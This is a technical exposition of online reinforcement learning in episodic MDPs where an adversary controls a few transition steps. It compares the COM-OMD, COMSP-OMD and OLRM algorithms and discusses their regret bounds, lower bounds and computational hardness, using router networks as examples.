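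No power of S or A with Λ in the exponent appears here, even though the COM has a separate entry for every condition. This is because the error for each entry includes the feasibility $\varrho_k(c)$ as a factor. Multiplying the weights by this factor turns them back into actual visit probabilities, which add up to 1 at each step however many conditions there are.

The learner's bias comes from estimates that are too low, partly because u is larger than the true μ. The same argument about interval widths bounds this part of the shortfall, but here the proof must let the implied transition probabilities differ between conditions, because the transition function that maximises u for one condition may not maximise it for another. The rest of the shortfall comes from γ, which lowers the learner's total estimate by at most γ times the sum of all feasibilities, a sum that contains an exponential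 factor.

The benchmark's bias is easier to control. Estimates that are too low on average only make the best policy look better than it is, which cannot make the bound worse. Estimates can still be too high by chance, but γ limits the total excess to order H/γ.

This leaves the mirror-descent regret. Apart from logarithms and a minor term, it is at most

$$\frac{HS^\Lambda}{\eta}+\eta KH(SA)^{\Lambda+1},$$

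and the two exponential factors have different origins.

The factor $S^\Lambda$ comes from a bound on the KL divergence between μ* and the learner's uniform starting point. This divergence is at most the total weight of μ* times a logarithm of the number of entries. At each step after the last adversarial one, the total weight is $S^\Lambda$, compared with 1 for an ordinary occupancy measure.

The factor $(SA)^{\Lambda+1}$ measures the noise in the loss estimates. A rare combination produces a large estimate when it occurs, but the learner puts little weight on it, and the two effects cancel. The noise is then at most the sum of the feasibilities over all combinations of s, a and c. One adversarial step has SA state-action pairs, and the probabilities of each pair's outcomes sum to 1, so the feasibilities add up to SA. For Λ adversarial steps the sum is at most $(SA)^\Lambda$, and the SA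 choices of current state and action contribute another factor of SA.

The best η makes the two expressions equal, and the result is

$$H\sqrt{S^\Lambda\cdot K(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}=HS^\Lambda\sqrt{KSA^{\Lambda+1}}.$$

With three states, two actions and two adversarial steps, the total weight is 3² = 9 and the noise factor is 6³ = 216, so the adversarial term is H√(1,944K).

The noise is smaller when the adversarial steps are consecutive. Each step after the first begins in the state where the previous one ended, so only the first state in a condition that links them can be chosen freely. The feasibilities then add up to at most $SA^\Lambda$, and the noise factor is $S^2A^{\Lambda+1}$, or 72 in the same example. The total weight is still $S^\Lambda$, so the bound for consecutive steps still grows exponentially with the number of adversarial steps, through powers of both S and A.

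### One decision for the whole block

A learner that competes only with Markov policies can avoid the exponential dependence on S. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a second algorithm, COMSP-OMD, for a single block of consecutive adversarial steps. When the learner reaches the block, it chooses a *sub-policy* σ, which fixes an action for every state at every step of the block. It doesn't choose again until the block ends, but its actions can still depend on the states it visits, because σ may prescribe different actions in different states.

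With three states, two actions and a block of two steps, a sub-policy consists of six choices, so there are 2⁶ = 64 sub-policies. After the block, the condition records only the state s in which the learner entered, the sub-policy σ, and the state s′ in which the learner left. This makes 3 × 64 × 3 = 576 conditions, more than the 108 that COM-OMD uses for the same block, but the regret bound is still smaller.

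One reason is that the learner gets information about many sub-policies at once. Suppose a packet enters the block at router 1, takes the upper link to router 3, and takes the lower link there. Of the 64 sub-policies, 16 make those same two choices and differ only at routers that the packet never visited. Given the adversary's moves in that episode, all 16 would have sent the packet along the same path. COMSP-OMD therefore gives all of them the same loss estimate. For steps after the block it is

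$$\hat\ell_h^k\big(s,a,(s',\sigma,s'')\big)=\frac{\ell_h^k(s,a)}{\sum_{\sigma'}u_h^k\big(s,a,(s',\sigma',s'')\big)+\gamma},$$

where s′ and s″ are the states in which the learner entered and left the block, and the sum runs over all sub-policies that agree with the observed choices. Sub-policies that disagree get an estimate of zero. The learner can work out which ones agree from its own trajectory, without knowing where the other links would have led.

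EXP4 shares feedback in the same way when every step is adversarial, with the same saving. The noise depends on the $A^\Lambda$ possible action sequences in the block rather than on the number of sub-policies. The noise factor is $S^2A^{\Lambda+1}$ when the entry states and the current state and action are included.

The other saving is in the total weight. COM-OMD copies the weights at every adversarial step, but COMSP-OMD treats the block as one long move with S possible outcomes and copies them only once. The total weight after the block is S instead of $S^\Lambda$. Balancing HS/η against $\eta KHS^2A^{\Lambda+1}$ gives

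$$\mathcal R_K^{\mathcal M}\le\tilde O\Big(H\sqrt{KS^3A^{\Lambda+1}}+\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+H^3S^2A\Big).$$

The tilde in the stated bound omits more than logarithmic factors. The KL divergence contains the logarithm of the number of conditions, which is about $S\Lambda \log A$ because there are $A^{S\Lambda}$ sub-policies. Keeping this term and adjusting $\eta$ would give roughly $H\sqrt{KS^4\Lambda A^{\Lambda+1}}$ for the adversarial term. The dependence on $S$ is still polynomial, but the power is higher than in the stated bound.

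The bound covers only Markov regret because each sub-policy is Markov. A history-dependent policy could choose its action at the second step of the block based on the router it came from at the first. One could add sub-policies with memory to the list, but the logarithm of their number grows as $S^\Lambda$, which would bring back the exponential factor. A block of one step has no earlier choice to remember, and the stated bounds of the two algorithms coincide.

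COMSP-OMD can also help when the adversarial steps are close together but not adjacent. The learner can treat a stochastic step as adversarial, since an adversary can make the same move every time. If steps 10 and 12 are adversarial, the learner can treat steps 10 to 12 as one block with Λ = 3. With three states and two actions, the stated adversarial term is then about 21√K per unit of H, compared with 44√K for COM-OMD with Λ = 2. However, the guarantee no longer extends to policies with memory.

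### Thirty steps, two of them adversarial

A regret bound is informative only once it falls below HK, the largest total loss the learner could suffer. For S = 3, A = 2, H = 30 and Λ = 2, with adversarial steps anywhere in the episode, the two terms that grow with K are

$$HS^\Lambda\sqrt{KSA^{\Lambda+1}}=30\cdot9\cdot\sqrt{24K}\approx1{,}323\sqrt K$$

and

$$\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}=900\cdot3\cdot\sqrt{2K}\approx3{,}818\sqrt K.$$

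Their sum, about 5,141√K, equals 30K when √K is about 171, which means K ≈ 29,000.

The transition term is nearly three times as large as the adversarial term, so in a problem of this size, learning the 27 ordinary moves adds more to the bound than handling the two that the adversary controls.

If all 29 moves are adversarial, the EXP4 bound for Markov regret is $H\sqrt{HSA^HK}$, apart from a logarithm of A. It falls below HK when

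$$K=HSA^H=30\cdot3\cdot2^{30}\approx9.7\times10^{10}.$$

This is more than three million times as many episodes. The comparison understates the difference because COM-OMD also competes with history-dependent policies. For those policies, the fully adversarial bound of Wang and colleagues has $6^{30}$, or about 2 × 10²³, in place of $2^{30}$.

These figures are more useful for showing how the bounds change with Λ than for predicting how long learning would take. They leave out constants and logarithms, and the required number of episodes grows with the square of any omitted factor. For example, a missing factor of 10 in the bound for COM-OMD would raise 29,000 episodes to 2.9 million. The figures also leave out the start-up term, which is 486,000 here and would by itself raise the threshold from 29,000 to about 57,000 episodes. The table gives the number of episodes after which each bound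 falls below HK, calculated in the same way.

| Adversarial steps, Λ | COM-OMD, steps anywhere | COM-OMD, consecutive steps | COMSP-OMD, consecutive steps, Markov regret only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 29,000 | 23,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 99,000 | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 850,000 | 78,000 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 12 million | 250,000 | 29,000 |

One or two adversarial steps add little to the requirement, because the transition term dominates in all three columns. When the adversarial steps can fall anywhere in the episode, the adversarial term becomes dominant at Λ = 3, and each further step multiplies the requirement by a factor that approaches $S^2A=18$. Throughout the table, COMSP-OMD's requirement stays close to the requirement for learning the ordinary moves.

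The bound in the COM-OMD column grows with the number of scattered adversarial steps, and from nine steps onwards it is larger than the EXP4 bound for an environment in which all 29 moves are adversarial. If only Markov regret matters, a learner facing nine such steps would therefore have a better guarantee if it used EXP4 and treated every move as adversarial, even though 20 of the moves never change.

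## How close are these guarantees to the best possible, in regret and in computing time?

COM-OMD's bound can't be the best possible for Markov regret, because EXP4 has a better guarantee when many adversarial steps are scattered. The bound is much closer to optimal for regret against policies with memory, where scattered adversarial steps can make its powers of S unavoidable. COM-OMD is also fast when Λ is small. The proof of the theorem that no fast algorithm exists doesn't rule this out, because it only covers learners that don't use memory within an episode.

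### Lower bounds for a few adversarial steps

Schlisselberg and colleagues prove lower bounds only for environments where every step is adversarial. No paper states lower bounds for smaller Λ, but they can be derived.

For Markov regret, the secret sequence of links from the fully adversarial case is enough. Suppose an ordinary first move sends each packet to a random one of S/2 pairs of routers, and the adversary controls the next Λ moves. Each pair has its own secret sequence of Λ + 1 links. Coin tosses again hide which router of a pair is good, and only a packet that follows the whole sequence gets slightly better odds at the last link. Each pair then poses a bandit problem with $A^{\Lambda+1}$ arms and receives about 2K/S episodes, so the regret is of order

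$$\frac S2\sqrt{A^{\Lambda+1}\cdot\frac{2K}{S}}=\sqrt{\frac{A^{\Lambda+1}SK}{2}}.$$

The adversarial steps needn't be consecutive, because the ordinary moves between them can leave every packet where it is.

In a variant that makes the bound depend on the horizon H, the last adversarial step comes early in the episode. Each packet can then stay at its router and incur the same loss, 0 or 1, at every remaining step, so a mistake adds about H times as much loss. But the secret no longer includes a link after the last adversarial move. With both changes, the bound becomes $H\sqrt{A^\Lambda SK}$.

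For history-dependent regret, the lower bound of Wang and colleagues is $\sqrt{(SA)^HK}$ for H decisions. Replacing H by Λ + 1 gives $\sqrt{(SA)^{\Lambda+1}K}$, but only if the adversary also chooses the router at which each packet enters the block, as it does in their construction. In the partially adversarial model, an ordinary move brings the packet to that router, so the transferred bound loses one factor of S under the root.

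To see this, suppose some algorithm had regret far below $\sqrt{S^\Lambda A^{\Lambda+1}K}$ whenever all packets entered at the same router. A learner facing Wang and colleagues' adversary could run S copies of it, one for each starting state, on about K/S episodes each. Its total regret would be far below

$$S\sqrt{S^\Lambda A^{\Lambda+1}\cdot\frac KS}=\sqrt{(SA)^{\Lambda+1}K},$$

which their theorem rules out.

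Scattered adversarial steps can force a higher power of S. One example has a single adversarial step with an ordinary move on either side, and two links per router.

1. The first move sends the packet to a random router x.
2. The adversary has drawn a fresh random routing table for the episode, and this table sends the packet from x to y.
3. An ordinary move sends the packet on to a random router z, where it takes its last link. Only this link has a loss.

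A secret rulebook assigns one link to each combination of x, y and z. In each episode, the adversary picks a router x* at random and looks up the destination y* for x* in its table. At every z, it then lowers the chance of a loss by ε on the link assigned to x*, y* and z.

A policy that follows the rulebook takes the favoured link whenever its packet came through x*, which happens in one episode out of S. In the other episodes its choice is no better than a guess, provided the rulebook is balanced, meaning that the y routers come in pairs and the rulebook assigns opposite links to the two routers in each pair. So the rulebook's link is better than the other by only ε/S on average, and a learner has to discover this separately for about S³/2 combinations. If the adversary makes the advantage just too small to detect in K episodes, the regret is of order $\sqrt{S^3K}$.

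With Λ such steps, each between ordinary moves, the rulebook has $S^{2\Lambda+1}$ entries. Balancing it at each step leaves $S^{2\Lambda+1}/2^\Lambda$ independent secrets, so the regret is of order $\sqrt{S^{2\Lambda+1}K/2^\Lambda}$ once K exceeds roughly $S^{4\Lambda+1}$. COM-OMD's bound for scattered steps contains the same power of S.

The table compares these lower bounds with the adversarial terms of the upper bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

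| Benchmark and position of the steps | Derived lower bound | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, consecutive | $\sqrt{SA^{\Lambda+1}K}$ | $H\sqrt{S^3A^{\Lambda+1}K}$ (COMSP-OMD) | $HS$ |
| Markov, scattered | $\sqrt{SA^{\Lambda+1}K}$ | $H\sqrt{S^{2\Lambda+1}A^{\Lambda+1}K}$ (COM-OMD) | $HS^\Lambda$ |
| History-dependent, consecutive | $\sqrt{S^\Lambda A^{\Lambda+1}K}$ | $H\sqrt{S^{\Lambda+2}A^{\Lambda+1}K}$ (COM-OMD) | $HS$ |
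| History-dependent, scattered | $\sqrt{S^{2\Lambda+1}K/2^\Lambda}$ | $H\sqrt{S^{2\Lambda+1}A^{\Lambda+1}K}$ (COM-OMD) | $H\sqrt{2^\Lambda A^{\Lambda+1}}$ |

When the adversarial steps are consecutive, the upper and lower bounds have the same exponential part and differ only by polynomial factors of H and S. If the block of adversarial steps ends early, the variant with the horizon reduces the ratio between the bounds for Markov regret to $S\sqrt A$.

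For history-dependent regret with scattered steps, the remaining ratio between the upper and lower bounds is mostly a power of A. The $A^{\Lambda+1}$ lower bound also applies in this case, since any lower bound on Markov regret is also a lower bound on history-dependent regret. It is unclear whether a single environment can force both exponential factors at once.

The most serious gap is for Markov regret with scattered steps. With ten states per step and three scattered adversarial steps, the factor $S^\Lambda$ is 1,000. Since the number of episodes grows with the square of the regret bound, this factor could mean a million times as many episodes as necessary. COM-OMD's bound contains powers of S because the algorithm competes with policies that have memory, whether or not the user cares about them. COMSP-OMD avoids these powers, but it requires the adversarial steps to form one block.

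### The best regret with no adversarial steps

An adversary that controls a few steps can choose not to change them, so every lower bound for fixed transitions also holds for larger Λ. The best rate for fixed transitions was unknown until 2026, when Li and Tsuchiya achieved regret of $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states at each step. This matches a lower bound known since 2018, which holds even if the learner sees the full losses.

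At Λ = 0, COM-OMD's term for learning the transitions is therefore larger than necessary by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$. In the network with 30 steps, three routers per step and two links, the term is about 3,818√K, compared with 402√K for the best rate.

UOB-REPS, the algorithm on which COM-OMD is based, has the same excess. The excess comes from the allowance for errors in the estimated transitions and from dividing each observed loss by an upper bound on the visit probability. Li and Tsuchiya replace both.

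Their algorithm treats the error in the transition estimates as part of the loss. Suppose the model predicts an average future loss of 3.0 after a link, and the packet lands at a router from which the model predicts 3.4. The difference of 0.4 is a temporal-difference error. These errors average zero if the model's transition probabilities are right, and otherwise their average is the amount by which the mistake changes the predicted loss. The algorithm estimates this amount and adds it to the losses it optimises, so the optimiser's regret bound covers it. Transition estimates then need only a fixed relative accuracy, and the algorithm freezes each one after a set number of observations.

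To avoid dividing by an upper bound, the algorithm spreads each observed loss over later episodes. Say the policy had a 1% chance of visiting a certain router and link, and the learner saw a loss of 1 there. The right estimate is 1/0.01 = 100, but the learner doesn't know the 1%. It can give the loss a weight of 1, pass the weighted loss to the optimiser in each later episode, and after each of them shrink the weight in proportion to a fresh estimate of the visit probability. A weight that shrinks by 1% per episode contributes 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. (The actual algorithm shrinks the weights more slowly and scales the loss down to match.)

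Several recent results had narrowed the gap. Tiapkin and colleagues first removed the extra dependence on the number of states for learners that see the full losses. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour then improved the dependence on the horizon in that setting. Kulkarni and colleagues, also in 2026, extended the better dependence on states to bandit feedback, using an earlier form of gradual loss delivery. The table shows how far each bound exceeds the lower bound, with S counted per step.

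| Algorithm | Feedback on losses | Factor above the lower bound | In the 30-step network |
|---|---|---|---|
| UOB-REPS | bandit | $\sqrt{HS}$ | 9.5 |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | full | $H^2$ | 900 |
| Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour | full | $\sqrt H$ | 5.5 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | bandit | $H^{3/2}$ | 164 |
| Li and Tsuchiya | bandit | 1 | 1 |

In this network, the bound of Kulkarni and colleagues is larger than the one for UOB-REPS. It becomes smaller only when each step has more than H² states (900 here).

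Li and Tsuchiya's result is optimal only for very long runs. Their bound adds to the main term a start-up term that grows with K only through logarithms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this start-up term is about 2.4 trillion in the 30-step network, compared with 486,000 for COM-OMD. It is this large because the algorithm needs more than a trillion observations of each possible transition in this network before it freezes its estimate for that transition. Until then, it discards the rest of any path that uses the transition. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, the total bound falls below COM-OMD's only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ episodes.

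The method optimises over ordinary occupancy measures, so it might also work with COMs, but nobody has shown this. With two scattered adversarial steps in the same network, it could reduce the part of the bound that grows with K from about 5,141√K to 1,725√K, but this would be useful only if the start-up term were much smaller.

### Why adversarial transitions are hard to compute with

An algorithm with low regret can still need a lot of computation between episodes. The Hedge algorithm for fully observed adversarial environments has polynomial regret but keeps a weight for each of $A^{HS}$ policies. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed that any fast algorithm with similar regret could also be used to learn parities with noise, a notoriously hard problem.

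In this problem, each example is a string of n bits with a label. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. If all the labels are correct, the learner can find the subset by solving linear equations. If some labels are wrong, the fastest known method takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that this version with wrong labels is hard.

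The reduction turns each example into a network with a north and a south router in every layer. The packet starts in the north. At layer i the learner can try to switch sides, which works only if the example's i-th bit is 1. The loss on the last link equals the label if the packet ends in the north, and 1 minus the label if it ends in the south. Ending in the north therefore amounts to predicting 0, and ending in the south to predicting 1.

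For the string 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the secret subset {1, 2, 5}, the matching policy tries to switch at layers 1, 2 and 5. It moves south at layer 1, stays there at layer 2 because that bit is 0, and returns north at layer 5. The bits at positions 1, 2 and 5 include two ones, an even number, so north is the correct prediction. Every subset has a Markov policy of this kind, so a fast learner with low Markov regret would predict labels almost as well as the best subset, which is the hard part of the parity problem.

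The reduction uses only the packet's path, so it applies to every learner, with or without memory. It holds even if the learner sees the network before acting and all the losses afterwards.

Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, found the same obstacle in Markov games, where learning a best response to an opponent that never changes its strategy is as hard as learning parities with noise. This hardness arises only if the opponent's strategy depends on the history of the episode, since against a fixed Markov strategy the learner faces an ordinary MDP.

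The computational difficulty arises only when the adversary varies both transitions and losses. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a fast algorithm for adversarial networks whose losses come from a fixed distribution, and fast algorithms also exist for adversarial losses with fixed transitions. For an adversary that varies both but uses only a small number G of different networks, the same paper gives a fast algorithm with regret of order G√K. For example, alternating between two transition functions causes no computational difficulty if the learner sees the one used after each episode.

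This is consistent with COM-OMD's running time, which is polynomial in $S^\Lambda$ and $A^\Lambda$. A string of n bits requires n adversarial moves, so Λ = n, and both quantities are $2^n$ here. Trying all $2^n$ subsets would take comparable time.

### An apparent contradiction at three adversarial steps

Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, states a much stronger result. Even with a horizon of 3, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per episode can achieve regret of order $K^{1-\delta}$ times a polynomial in S, for any δ > 0, unless NP ⊆ BPP. Few computer scientists believe that NP ⊆ BPP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

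In Brown's construction the adversary also picks the starting state. With a fixed start, the horizon becomes 4 and there are three adversarial moves. For Λ = 3, COM-OMD runs in time polynomial in S³, A³ and K, and its adversarial term is

$$H\sqrt{KS^5A^4}.$$

With two actions, the bound is 16S^{5/2}√K, a polynomial in S times √K. It covers history-dependent regret and therefore Markov regret. If both theorems held as stated, they would imply NP ⊆ BPP.

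Brown's proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every clause in a list is true. A clause is a statement like "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". The construction has a state for each variable, and the two actions stand for true and false. In each episode the adversary draws a clause and takes the learner to the states for its three variables, one at a time. As soon as an action makes the clause true, the learner earns a reward of 1 and the rest of the episode no longer matters. If none of the three actions makes the clause true, the learner earns nothing.

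A Markov policy chooses a value for each variable at each step without knowing which variables came before. It may choose different values at different steps, so Brown includes all six orders of each clause. The policy's average reward therefore depends on how many clauses a single assignment can satisfy. If a learner with low regret played Markov policies, one could derive an assignment from a good policy in its run. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that finding an assignment that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses is NP-hard, even if some assignment satisfies them all.

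That last extraction fails if the learner remembers its path. If no two clauses use the same three variables, a learner that has passed through x₁ and x₂ and arrives at x₅ knows which clause it is in. It can then choose the value of x₅ that makes that clause true, even if it chooses the opposite value in another clause. It earns the full reward in every episode even if no assignment satisfies the whole formula, so its behaviour does not show whether the formula is satisfiable. COM-OMD can learn this kind of policy because its condition records the states and actions at the adversarial steps.

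So the proof rules out only fast learners that play a Markov policy in each episode, including those that draw one at random, although the theorem is stated for all fast learners. A 2013 algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had already suggested that other learners could be fast. It is designed for a small number of networks and also chooses actions based on the path so far. Its regret depends on the number of networks or the number of possible histories, whichever is smaller. With three or four steps, the number of histories is polynomial in the number of states and actions, so the algorithm has low regret and runs fast when the learner sees each network afterwards.

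A hardness proof that Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour published in 2004 had a related flaw. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues objected in an early version of their paper that the proof assumed a learner that fixes a deterministic policy before seeing the state. A learner only has to choose an action for the state it is in. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour have since withdrawn the claim.

### What this means for a faster algorithm

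COM-OMD's running time is manageable only for small blocks. With ten states per step, two actions and three consecutive adversarial steps, it has to distinguish 80,000 conditions after the block. If the three steps are scattered, there are 8 million. COMSP-OMD has the better bound for Markov regret, but it keeps a separate entry for every sub-policy. The same example has $2^{30}$ sub-policies, which give about 107 billion conditions once entry and exit states are included. With 20 states per step and three consecutive adversarial steps, COMSP-OMD has about 5 × 10²⁰ conditions, compared with 1.28 million for COM-OMD.

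Schlisselberg and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could keep COMSP-OMD's regret and run in time polynomial in S, H, K and $A^\Lambda$. Brown's construction partly answers this with two actions and Λ = 3. There $A^\Lambda$ is only 8, so the algorithm would have to run in time polynomial in S and K. No such algorithm can play a Markov policy in every episode unless NP ⊆ BPP.

This rules out any fast implementation that plays as COMSP-OMD does. In Brown's environment, COMSP-OMD draws one sub-policy for the whole block, and its last action depends only on that sub-policy and the current state. Each draw is therefore a Markov policy, and one could read an assignment from it. A fast algorithm would have to use memory within the block, even though its benchmark uses none.

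The question is still open for learners with memory. The parity reduction doesn't settle it, because a running time polynomial in $A^\Lambda = 2^n$ is long enough to try every subset. COM-OMD uses memory to learn fast for any fixed Λ, but the exponent of S in both its running time and its regret grows with Λ. The algorithm that Schlisselberg and colleagues have in mind would need the same exponent for every Λ.

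They raise a similar question about learners that see all transitions and losses after each episode. For these learners, the best Markov regret is polynomial even if every step is adversarial, so computing time is the only obstacle. An algorithm with that regret and a running time exponential only in Λ would face the same restriction, in that it could not rely on Markov policies alone if its running time for Λ = 3 were polynomial in S.

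## What if the agent does not know where the adversarial steps are?

COM-OMD and COMSP-OMD need a list of the adversarial steps. An operator who suspects that an intruder controls two of thirty layers, but doesn't know which two, can't supply one. Schlisselberg and colleagues remove this requirement by running many copies of COM-OMD, but their regret bound then grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of √K. A method from 2013 learns during the run which transitions to treat as adversarial. It keeps the √K rate, but its regret is measured only against the policy with the best worst-case performance.

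The problem is much easier if the agent knows that the adversarial step is one of a few candidates. If it must be step 14, 15 or 16, the agent can treat all three as adversarial. With three states and two actions, this only raises the number of episodes before the bound becomes informative from about 19,000 to about 36,000. An agent with no idea which step is adversarial would have to treat every step that way, which brings back the exponential dependence on the horizon.

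### One copy for every possible set of steps

There are 435 ways to choose two steps out of 30, though only 406 matter because no move follows the last decision. The reduction starts one copy of COM-OMD for each choice. One copy has the correct pair of adversarial steps, and every other copy treats at least one adversarial step as if its odds were fixed.

An outer algorithm, EXP3, chooses among the copies. EXP3 is Hedge adapted to bandit feedback, and each copy is one arm. An episode runs as follows.

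1. EXP3 draws copy i with probability ν(i).
2. The learner follows that copy's policy for the whole episode.
3. Copy i receives the trajectory, with every loss divided by ν(i), and updates itself. The other 434 copies learn nothing.
4. EXP3 divides the episode's total loss by ν(i) and lowers the weight of copy i accordingly.

The other copies can't simply use the same data, because each copy's loss estimates are valid only for episodes played with its own policy.

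EXP3 only compares the copies' losses and does not identify which steps are adversarial, so a copy with the wrong list can stay in use if it performs well.

### Why the regret grows as K^(2/3)

A bandit algorithm guarantees that the learner does about as well as the best arm did during the run. *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) explains that this guarantee is weak when the arms are themselves learning. A copy that explores at first and would do well later may lose its weight before it has trained enough.

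Suppose the right copy loses 12 per episode until it has trained for 20,000 episodes and 10 after that, while some wrong copy always loses 11. With a learning rate of 0.001, the right copy's weight falls to less than 1% of the wrong copy's after about 5,000 episodes, and to about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. The outer algorithm then rarely chooses the right copy, so it gets little further training. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for some pairs of learning algorithms, one of which would have constant regret on its own, every outer algorithm has linear regret, so no outer algorithm can fix this problem in general.

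Schlisselberg and colleagues prevent starvation by giving every copy a probability of at least ξ in every episode. The right copy then still learns, but from less data and noisier losses. If EXP3 chooses it with probability ν, its losses arrive 1/ν times too large, which is correct on average but makes their mean square up to 1/ξ times larger. This raises the adversarial term of its regret by a factor of $1/\sqrt\xi$. The forced choices also have a cost. There are about $H^\Lambda$ copies, so the forced choices take up about $\xi H^\Lambda K$ episodes, each with a loss of at most H. The two main costs are therefore

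$$\frac{HS^\Lambda\sqrt{KSA^{\Lambda+1}}}{\sqrt{\xi}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \xi H^{\Lambda+1}K.$$

More exploration reduces one and increases the other. They balance when ξ shrinks as $K^{-1/3}$, and both then grow as $K^{2/3}$. The leading term of the theorem is

$$H^{1+\Lambda/3}\,S^{(2\Lambda+1)/3}\,A^{(\Lambda+1)/3}\,K^{2/3}.$$

With S = 3, A = 2, H = 30, Λ = 2 and a million episodes, this is about 36 million, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 30 million, so the bound guarantees nothing yet. If the learner knows which two steps are adversarial, the corresponding term is 1.3 million and the whole bound is about 5.6 million. The balanced ξ is about 0.0013, which guarantees each of the 435 copies only about 1,300 of the million episodes, yet forced choices among the copies take up 58% of the run.

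Two details of the published theorem need correcting. Its formula for ξ contains an extra factor of $H^{2/3}$, which in this example would make the forced probabilities add up to more than 5. Removing it gives the leading term as stated. The proof also counts the error from learning the ordinary transitions at only one step instead of summing it over all H steps. When summed, that error contributes about 104 million at K = 10⁶, more than the leading term. The bound then becomes informative only after more than 100 million episodes, compared with about 29,000 when the learner knows which steps are adversarial.

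The learner still needs Λ or an upper bound on it. If the bound is too high, the theorem still applies, because some copy's list will contain all the adversarial steps along with a few ordinary ones. But each additional step multiplies the leading term by $(HS^2A)^{1/3}$, or about 8 here, and raising the bound from 2 to 3 increases the number of copies from 435 to 4,060. If the bound is too low, no copy has a complete list and the theorem doesn't apply.

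### Whether √K is possible

Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that $K^{2/3}$ is the best rate. They attribute the rate to the generic reduction and its forced exploration, and suggest designing algorithms that reason about which steps may be adversarial.

A better outer algorithm might be enough. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier combinations of bandit algorithms had the same problem, with $K^{2/3}$ regret even when every base algorithm had √K regret on its own. Their method, CORRAL, restores √K for many base algorithms. As a copy's losses add up, its probability shrinks only in inverse proportion to them, whereas under EXP3 it can shrink exponentially. CORRAL also raises the learning rate of a copy whose probability has become small, so the copy can recover quickly if it improves.

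The guarantee requires the base algorithms to be stable, meaning that their regret must not grow too fast when they receive losses less often and scaled up. If scaling the losses up by a factor ρ multiplies regret by at most √ρ, CORRAL's regret with M copies is about √M times that of the best copy running alone. With 435 copies, not knowing which steps are adversarial would multiply regret by about 21, but regret would still grow as √K.

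The main terms of COM-OMD's bound grow this way, but its start-up term grows in proportion to ρ. CORRAL also passes only a loss to the chosen algorithm, while COM-OMD needs the whole trajectory. The theorem therefore doesn't cover COM-OMD as it stands, but it makes a √K bound look plausible.

### Trusting each transition until it fails a test

*Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) assumes that an unknown set F of state-action pairs is adversarial, rather than a set of steps. This suits a robot that may reach an obstacle at any time. Pairs outside F have fixed, unknown transition probabilities. The adversary may change the transitions of a pair in F at every visit, and may react to the whole history and to the learner's strategy.

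For each pair, the learner does know an *uncertainty set*, the list of all transition probabilities that an adversary could choose there. In the simplest version it also knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 per step. (Lim and colleagues use rewards, so higher is better.)

The target is V*, the highest expected reward per episode that a learner could guarantee against the worst adversary if it knew F and all the fixed probabilities. Regret is the total shortfall from V*.

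The algorithm, OLRM, extends UCRL2, a standard algorithm for fixed but unknown MDPs that gives every little-tried action the benefit of the doubt. It starts with an empty list of suspects and repeats these steps:

1. Working backwards from the end of the episode, it computes a value for every state and action. For a suspect pair it assumes the worst transition in the uncertainty set. For any other pair it uses the observed frequencies and adds a bonus that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ after N visits.
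2. It follows the policy with the highest values until the number of visits to some pair has doubled or some pair fails the test below. A pair that fails joins the list of suspects.

The test compares the value that the learner expected after each visit to a pair with the value of the state where it ended up. Let $\tilde V_j$ be the learner's estimated values for the next step at the time of visit j, $\hat P_j$ its estimated transition probabilities, and $s'_j$ the actual next state. After n visits, the pair fails if

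$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{s'}\hat P_j(s')\,\tilde V_j(s')-\tilde V_j(s'_j)\Big)>5H\sqrt{nS\log\frac{4SAH\tau^2}{\delta}},$$

where τ is the number of steps so far, S counts all states, and δ controls the probability of error. For a pair with fixed probabilities, good and bad surprises largely cancel, so the sum grows only as √n and the pair almost never fails. The test ignores transitions that merely look irregular. Only disappointing ones push the sum up.

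With high probability, the regret is at most of order

$$SH^{3/2}\sqrt{AK},$$

ignoring logarithms. This is the rate Lim and colleagues give for UCRL2 when nothing is adversarial. It doesn't depend on how many pairs are adversarial, and no factor is exponential. The proof shows that the learner's estimates are never below V*, with high probability. As long as every pair passes, the rewards must nearly keep up with these estimates. If they don't, some pair fails, and from then on the learner values that pair by its worst case.

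OLRM2, a variant for tasks without episodes, has regret of order $SD\sqrt{A\tau}$ after τ steps, where D measures how much the starting state can affect total reward under the optimal worst-case policy.

### Why running averages are not enough

Lim and colleagues built an example with three routes. The safe route earns 0.18 per step. Route 2 leads to state x and route 3 to state y. Normally, both states lead to regions that earn 0.25. When the adversary attacks, x leads to y instead, and y leads to a region that earns 0.01.

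Suppose a learner without the test spends a million steps on each of the two risky routes before the attack and then a million on route 2 during it. Its records for y are half good and half bad, so it values y at 0.13. Its records for x show the good region half the time and y the other half, so it values x at 0.19. That is still higher than the safe route's value, so the learner stays on route 2 even though it now earns 0.01. Over the three million steps it collects 510,000, compared with 540,000 for the safe route. The learner overvalues x because the two states go bad at the same time, but its calculation treats them as independent.

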